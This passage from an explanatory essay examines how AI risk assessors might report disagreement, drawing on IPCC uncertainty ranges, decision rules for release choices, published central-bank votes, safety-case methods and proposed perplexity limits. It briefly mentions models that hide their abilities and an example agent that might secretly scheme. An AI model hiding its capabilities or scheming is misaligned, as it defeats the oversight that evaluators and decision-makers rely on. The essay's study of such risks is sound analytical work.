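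The next two reports handled the ice differently. The table gives each one's range for its highest-emissions scenario. (The scenarios and starting dates differ slightly, so the figures are only roughly comparable.)

| Report | Main range | What the IPCC did with rapid ice loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 0.26–0.59 m by the 2090s | Left it out of the range and mentioned it in the text |
| 2013 | 0.52–0.98 m by 2100 | Included faster ice flow. Added that a collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could contribute several tenths of a metre more |
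| 2021 | 0.63–1.01 m by 2100 | Kept the main range, and drew a separate line for a "low-likelihood, high-impact" outcome approaching 2 m |

The IPCC rates its confidence in a finding from very low to very high, based on how strong the evidence is and how far experts agree. Where it can estimate a probability, it also uses words with fixed meanings. "Likely" means a chance of at least 66%, and "very likely" at least 90%. The 2021 range of 0.63–1.01 metres is a likely range, so there may be up to a one in three chance that the true figure falls outside it. The IPCC has low confidence in the 2-metre line, which draws partly on expert judgements weighted by Cooke's method and partly on a disputed model in which tall ice cliffs collapse under their own weight.

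A town planning a beach promenade can reasonably use the main range, while the builders of a nuclear power station on the coast should look at the 2-metre line. Neither has to wait for glaciologists to agree. Anthropic's ratings have no comparable published scale. An AI assessor could report risks in the same way as the sea-level projections, with a range for the dangers that tests can measure and a separate, low-confidence description of what might happen if a model were hiding its abilities.

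The drawback is that a frightening line on a graph attracts attention whatever its label. In 2024 Mathieu Morlighem and colleagues published simulations suggesting that one of Antarctica's most vulnerable glaciers would not undergo that kind of cliff collapse this century. Because the IPCC kept the cliff model out of its main range, it can lower that separate line without reworking its central projection. The fixed vocabulary can also be misread. Van der Bles and colleagues note that people differ considerably in how they interpret words like "likely", so the numbers should appear beside the words.

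### Which style is easier to manipulate?

Stirling's years on advisory committees led him to think that single verdicts are the easiest advice to manipulate. He describes committees on toxic substances spending hours negotiating one interpretation, when he thinks writing down why members disagreed would often have been more accurate and perhaps quicker. He argues that politicians want a single answer partly because it lets them pass on the blame.

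This is plausible because someone can change a verdict from "moderate" to "low" by editing one word, and outsiders may never learn that anyone argued for "moderate". To remove a position from a map, someone has to silence or discredit the person who holds it. Stirling believes that someone tried to do this to him during the GM Science Review, and that the open format helped to expose the pressure. However, this is only one case, and the account comes from Stirling himself.

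The opposing worry is that a map of disagreement leaves a developer free to choose. If the imagined company's assessors write "do not release", managers who want to release have to overrule them, and the document will look terrible if something goes wrong. If the assessors write that five of them favour release, two want restrictions and one objects to the standard used, the managers can quote the five and add that reasonable people disagree. Stirling himself warns in *Towards innovation democracy?* (Stirling, 2014) that when people interpret uncertainties "in expedient ways", even scientific evidence can reflect vested interests.

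Who gains from open disagreement depends largely on what happens by default. Cigarettes stayed on sale until someone proved harm, so disagreement helped the sellers. Under the EU's code of practice, a company must decide that the risk is acceptable before it goes ahead, so unresolved disagreement should count against release, although the company itself makes that judgement. Campaigners already count it that way. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, from If Anyone Builds It, treats the lack of consensus as a sign of an immature technical field. A developer could cite the same lack of consensus to argue that nobody has established the danger.

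The experiments on trust can't settle this, because they measured what ordinary readers thought of a message, and a manipulator mainly targets the person making the decision. Stirling's claim rests on his experience, and the worry about developers rests on an analogy with tobacco. A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give writers the same file of evidence about a model and pay them a bonus if readers choose to release it. Half the writers would produce a verdict and half a map of the disagreement and uncertainty, and neither group could state anything false. Officials who had never seen the file would then each read one document and decide whether to release the model, and the researchers could compare their decisions with those of officials who had read all the evidence.

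## How can a decision be taken while the disagreement stays visible?

A company that receives a map of disagreement still has to decide whether to release its model, restrict it or hold it back. It doesn't have to settle who is right before deciding, but it needs to know which disagreements would change its choice. Decision theorists have devised several rules for this, and some public bodies have made decisions for decades while their members openly disagreed.

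### One table, four rules

Suppose each of the imagined company's assessors holds either the low-risk view, that the new model would help hardly anyone build a biological weapon, or the high-risk view, that it would help some people a great deal. The losses in the table are invented and in arbitrary units. They include both harm from attacks and the benefits people miss if they can't use the model.

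| | Loss if the low-risk view is right | Loss if the high-risk view is right |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | 100 |
| Staged release | 10 | 40 |
| Hold back | 50 | 0 |

The most familiar rule is to choose the option with the lowest expected loss, weighting each possible loss by its probability. If p is the chance that the high-risk view is right, the expected loss is 100p for release, 10 + 30p for staged release and 50 − 50p for holding back. Release and staged release have equal expected losses when p is one in seven, or about 14%, and staged release and holding back have equal expected losses when p is 50%. Under this rule, the company should release the model if p is below about 14%, hold it back if p is above 50%, and choose staged release in between.

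The assessors therefore don't have to agree on p, only on which band it falls in. One who says 16% and another who says 48% differ threefold, but both should choose staged release. Two who say 13% and 15% should choose differently, but the wrong choice adds little expected loss (at 13%, the expected loss is 13 for release and 13.9 for staged release). If the estimates are 5% and 60%, the disagreement is worth more of the company's time and more tests.

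Two other rules don't need probabilities. The worst-case rule picks the option whose largest possible loss is smallest. The largest losses are 100 for release, 40 for staged release and 50 for holding back, so this rule favours staged release. Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. An option's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best option in the same circumstances. The best option in each column has a loss of zero, so the regrets equal the losses and this rule also favours staged release.

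Both rules appeal to people who distrust every expert's probability, but neither uses p, even when everyone agrees that it is tiny. If all eight assessors put p at 1 in 1,000, the expected loss would be 0.1 for release and about 10 for staged release, yet both rules would still select staged release.

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed robust decision making, which is more a way of improving a plan than of ranking options. An analyst tests a promising plan under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, finds where it fails, and changes it to cope with those cases. The company might start with staged release and count any loss above 50 as a failure. The plan passes on the numbers in the table, but it would fail if thieves took over verified customers' accounts and pushed the loss up to 80. The company could then monitor for stolen accounts and prepare to suspend access.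 The result is a better plan and a list of the conditions under which it would still fail, which is close to Stirling's conditional advice. But someone has to choose which assumptions to vary, so the method won't reveal a danger that nobody has thought of.

### How much depends on the losses

Each row of the next table changes one part of the invented example and keeps the rest.

| Change to the losses | Release is best if p is below | Holding back is best if p is above | Minimax regret favours |
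|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 50% | Staged release |
| Staged release costs 60, not 40, if the high-risk view is right | 20% | 40% | Holding back |
| Holding back costs 20, not 50, if the low-risk view is right | 14% | 20% | Holding back |
| All losses under the high-risk view are ten times larger | 1.6% | 9.1% | Holding back |
| Rivals sell a similar model, so the losses under the high-risk view are 100, 90 and 80 | 50% | 80% | Staged release |

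Whether the pooling rule changes the decision depends on the losses. If the assessors' estimates of p were as far apart as those of the two groups of 2023, the linear average would be 10.1% and the geometric mean of odds would be 1.7%. Both averages favour release with the original losses, but with the tenfold losses the linear average favours holding back and the geometric mean favours staged release.

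In the last row, the worst-case rule favours holding back, because that option's largest possible loss, 80, is the smallest of the three. Minimax regret favours staged release, because it counts only the harm that the company's own choice could have prevented. The row also shows the effect of comparing the model with rivals already on sale, which the eighth assessor objected to. When p is 45%, a company that assumes its rivals' models will stay on sale should release its own. If the companies could all hold back together, the original table would be the better guide, and in that table release is the worst of the three options at 45%.

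Minimax regret also has the weakness that adding an option nobody wants can change the result. Suppose someone proposes abandoning the whole line of models. This would bring a loss of 80 if the low-risk view is right, but a gain of 20 if the high-risk view is right, because the company would also avoid building more dangerous successors. Regret under the high-risk view is now measured from that gain, so the largest regret becomes 120 for release, 60 for staged release, 50 for holding back and 80 for abandoning the models. The rule now selects holding back over staged release, although neither option's losses have changed. As in the studies of climate engineering, whoever draws up the list of options has some influence over the result.

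### Harm that nobody can undo

All these rules work poorly when an outcome is irreversible. To calculate an expected loss, someone has to assign a number to human extinction, and people disagree about whether to count only those alive today or also everyone who might have lived later. If the losses under the high-risk view were a hundred times larger, the limit for release would fall to about 0.17%. If the loss were infinite, any chance of it above zero would rule out release, and would also rule out holding back if that might leave the field to a more reckless company.

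Minimizing expected loss is also easier to defend when there are many similar decisions. An insurer that follows this rule across thousands of policies can expect good and bad luck to roughly cancel out, but no later decision could make up for extinction.

The worst-case rule and minimax regret have the opposite problem. They give great influence to whoever imagines the worst outcome, even one as far-fetched as the polywater disaster. Robust decision making relies partly on correcting a plan when it starts to fail, which doesn't help if the first failure can't be reversed.

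One partial remedy is to put a value on keeping options open. If p is 30%, the best choice in the original table is staged release, with an expected loss of 19. If a test could establish for certain which view was right, the company could choose the best option and lose nothing. It should therefore be willing to wait for the result if the delay would add a loss of less than 19. Real tests are less conclusive and so worth less. But a company that has already published the model's weights can't use even a perfect result. Delay can also do irreversible harm, for example if a patient dies waiting for a drug that the model would have helped to find.

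### A committee that publishes its votes

Stirling's example of plural advice is the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which has set Britain's main interest rate since 1997. Five of its nine members are senior Bank officials, including the governor, and the finance minister appoints the other four from outside. Each member has one vote, and the governor breaks ties. When the Bank announces a decision, it publishes how each member voted and why. Since November 2025 the minutes have included a statement from each member.

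That month the committee voted 5–4 to keep the rate at 4%, with the minority wanting a cut to 3.75%. The governor, Andrew Bailey, voted with the majority but said he was waiting for more evidence that inflation was coming down for good. Inflation fell from 3.8% in September to 3.2% in November. In December Bailey voted for the cut, the other eight members voted as they had before, and it passed 5–4. Anyone who read the November minutes could have worked out that the next decision might depend on Bailey's view of the inflation figures.

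Sometimes no option has a majority on the committee. In August 2025 four members wanted to keep the rate at 4.25%, four wanted to cut it to 4%, and Alan Taylor wanted 3.75%. In a second vote Taylor supported the smaller cut, giving it a majority. This was fairly easy to resolve because interest rates lie on a scale, and someone who wants a large cut will usually prefer a small one to none. An AI panel could order its options from full release to no release, but it might include someone like the adviser in the earlier example, who thought restrictions only create false comfort and ranked the middle option last. The panel should agree in advance how to handle a three-way split.

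Research on committees gives this design some support. In separate experiments at Princeton and the Bank of England, groups of students steered a simulated economy better than individuals did. This is evidence for deciding by committee but not for publishing the votes. On publication, the economist Petra Gerlach-Kristen found in 2004 that dissents in the Bank committee's published votes helped outsiders predict its later decisions. When some members wanted a higher interest rate than the majority, a rise became more likely.

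Publishing a committee's discussions can discourage dissent. In 1993 the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee agreed to publish full transcripts of its meetings with a five-year delay. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members then became less willing to voice disagreement. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat also found more conformity, but they found better preparation too and judged the overall effect to be positive. An AI company could publish each assessor's final position and reasons, but not the discussion that led to them.

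The Bank began publishing votes when it gained independence from the government, so it is unclear whether publishing them has improved its decisions. Inflation stayed close to target for most of the committee's first decade but reached 11.1% in October 2022. Soaring energy prices caused much of that rise, but as late as September 2021 every member voted to keep the interest rate at 0.1%. When all the members make the same mistake, publishing their votes gives no warning of it. In 2023 a House of Lords committee criticised the Bank for too little diversity of thought.

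The committee has several advantages over an AI company. It meets eight times a year, usually moves the rate by a quarter of a percentage point, and can reverse a mistake at the next meeting. New inflation figures come out every month. The government sets the 2% inflation target, so members argue about how to reach it rather than what counts as success. They also don't work for the banks whose profits depend on the vote. An AI release is most like an interest rate decision when the company sells access to a model on its own servers, because it can withdraw that access later, and least like one when the company publishes the weights.

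Published dissent can also help people making their own decisions. In November 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration asked eleven outside advisers whether one trial could serve as the main evidence that aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, worked. Ten voted no and one was uncertain. The agency approved the drug anyway in June 2021, and three advisers resigned. The advisers' votes and reasons were public, so doctors and insurers could take them into account. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, made its own assessment and in 2022 limited coverage mostly to patients in trials. A hospital or ministry considering an AI model could use the assessors' dissent in the same way, even if the developer had overruled it.

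### Safety cases that keep the objections

A safety case can also record dissent if its format requires it. In Assurance 2.0, a method Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby introduced in 2021, authors set out the argument for safety, the "defeaters" (reasons a claim might be wrong) and the doubts that remain after addressing them. They aim for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning they know of no credible information that would overturn the conclusion.

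Stating confidence in numbers helps because small doubts add up. Suppose a safety case depends on eight claims all being true, and each is judged 95% likely. If the claims are independent, the chance that all eight are true is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. It could be as low as 60% if no two claims can be false together, or as high as 95% if the claims are either all true or all false. A reader who sees only "high confidence" beside each claim might not realise that the argument as a whole could be much less certain than any single claim.

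Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, extend the method to the decision-maker. They worry that companies are in a hurry, and that AI can now write a coherent safety case that nobody at the company really understands. They therefore want an "understanding basis" to accompany the argument. In it, the argument's authors show that the argument is coherent, that it rests on evidence, that its simplifications are "true enough" for the decision, and that they can explain any conflict with outside sources.

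The check on simplifications would have been useful at the imagined company. Five of the assessors consider the simplification "The filter stops 97% of attempts" true enough and two do not, and the company would have to defend it openly in the safety case.

The decision-maker then writes a "personal understanding statement", claiming that she understands the case well enough to decide. She has to show that she can explain the case, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. She also lists what she doesn't understand and whether that matters. For example, an examiner might ask the head of the imagined company how the verdict would change if the filter's failure rate rose to 30%. If she couldn't answer, she would be relying on the verdict without understanding what it depends on.

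Barrett and colleagues tried the method on RobotCorp, a fictional company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. The danger was that the agent might scheme, or secretly pursue its own goals. The exercise led them to change the system and the decision as well as the argument. One claim, about taking the agent out of service, raised three timing problems: the delay between detecting trouble and responding, the chance that the model would become more capable in the meantime, and the code already in robots customers had bought. They also applied the method to the argument that building superhuman AI would kill everyone, which has to rest largely on theory because nobody can measure such a system yet.

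This is evidence that people can write such documents, but not that they make better decisions with them. The researchers played the roles themselves and never gave the tests to a real decision-maker, and Bloomfield co-invented Assurance 2.0. A developer could also record an objection and dismiss it with a weak reply. To prevent that, the critic should write the objection in her own words and state whether the reply satisfied her.

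Labelling each objection by the kind of response it needs would help. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) sorts problems into three kinds: there is no scientific consensus, AI practice conflicts with established risk management, or people know what to do but haven't done it. A company can fix the last kind before release, but it may have to decide without an answer to the first. The paper also shows how dissent can get lost. It notes that its authors don't necessarily endorse everything in it, but readers can't tell from this who disagrees about what.

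### Outside reviews and conditions for reversal

Developers could publish an outside review beside their own conclusion, much as METR's review of Anthropic's report let readers compare the reasons behind two ratings of "low". The review would be most useful if it came out on the day of the release decision, before customers started to rely on the model, and if the developer could not veto it. The developer would still decide, but it would have to explain publicly why it disagreed with the reviewer.

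The company can also set in advance the conditions that would reverse its verdict, which goes further than the staged decisions that Britain's nuclear waste committee recommended. Ziosi and colleagues describe a usual sequence in which an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk before it analyses the risk. This order makes it harder to change the criteria after seeing the result.

At the imagined company, for example, the majority and the two assessors who worry about shared attacks make different predictions. The company could release the model and have independent testers try 1,000 attacks a month, using whatever methods are circulating online. About 30 attacks should get through if the filter still misses 3%, and about 100 if attackers have shared their methods and the failure rate has risen to 10%. The company could promise to restrict the model to verified customers if 50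 or more get through in a month. With a true failure rate of 3%, and attacks that succeed or fail independently, the chance of reaching 50 in a given month is less than 1 in 1,000. At 10%, the testers would almost certainly reach it. The two assessors would be outvoted, but the company would have promised to act if they turn out to be right.

Such a condition works only for dangers that someone can detect in time. It would not help with a model that hides its abilities or one whose weights are already public. The company could also rewrite the condition when it becomes inconvenient, so an outside body should hold the original wording. If the company changes the condition, it should state what the verdict would have been under the old one.

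### Could one number limit everyone?

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed conditions of this kind for the whole industry, based largely on a measure called perplexity. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for perplexity as a common yardstick in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Under the proposal, companies would agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

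Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and lower is better. If the model gives the correct next token (a word or part of a word) a probability of one in four each time, its perplexity is 4. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called the pretraining loss because they measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, while OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability that models gave the correct token rose from about 37% to more than 45%.

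Most of that change is recent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

A week after Pachocki's essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, set out the broader principle in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and these limits can loosen as safety methods improve. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they argue that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies aren't left behind. This is the problem in the last row of the table of losses, where a company gains little by holding back alone. But Constantin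 notes that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the essay a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

The proposal is attractive mainly because companies could accept it without agreeing on the chance of catastrophe, just as the assessors only had to agree on a band. A perplexity limit is also more definite than a word like "low".

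Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve, offered to work on shared measures and called loss "an excellent research tool". But he argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could game it, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss does not measure the effects of this later stage of training, in which developers reward a model for doing tasks well.

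OpenAI's history supports Kaplan's point about what the measure misses. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Loss also differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later (Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's loss would therefore have done little to stop the progress between those two models.

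Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much a limit on loss would slow progress. Using 19 open-weight models released between January 2025 and July 2026, he fitted an equation that predicts a model's capability score from its loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. By that measure, a limit would at most halve the pace of progress, with a margin of error of 35% to 75% of the current pace. Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to the leading companies' models. A limit would also give those companies more reason to improve the later stages of training, so the slowdown could be smaller.

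Companies could game a perplexity limit too. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, because it would give no probability to any text containing that letter, so it would comply with any limit. An auditor would easily notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Companies could also keep discovering better training methods without using them, and then improve their models suddenly when the limit was loosened or someone broke it.

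Larsen and colleagues still think the limit would do more good than harm if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because it would provide more time and the companies could improve the standard later. However, they prefer other ways of slowing AI development. That seems a fair judgement of a limit on perplexity alone, but Pachocki also proposed "other measurements", and he acknowledges in his essay that perplexity is hard to compare across companies and doesn't account for advances outside pretraining.

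Companies could instead agree to stop when a model crosses any one of several limits. If one limit had been on loss and another on capability scores, o3 could have crossed the capability limit without coming near the loss limit. Having several limits would make gaming harder, but it would also cause more false alarms and create more thresholds to argue about. The companies would still need a way to decide when to start again. Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Experts will disagree about that as well, so whoever decides should publish the dissenting opinions.
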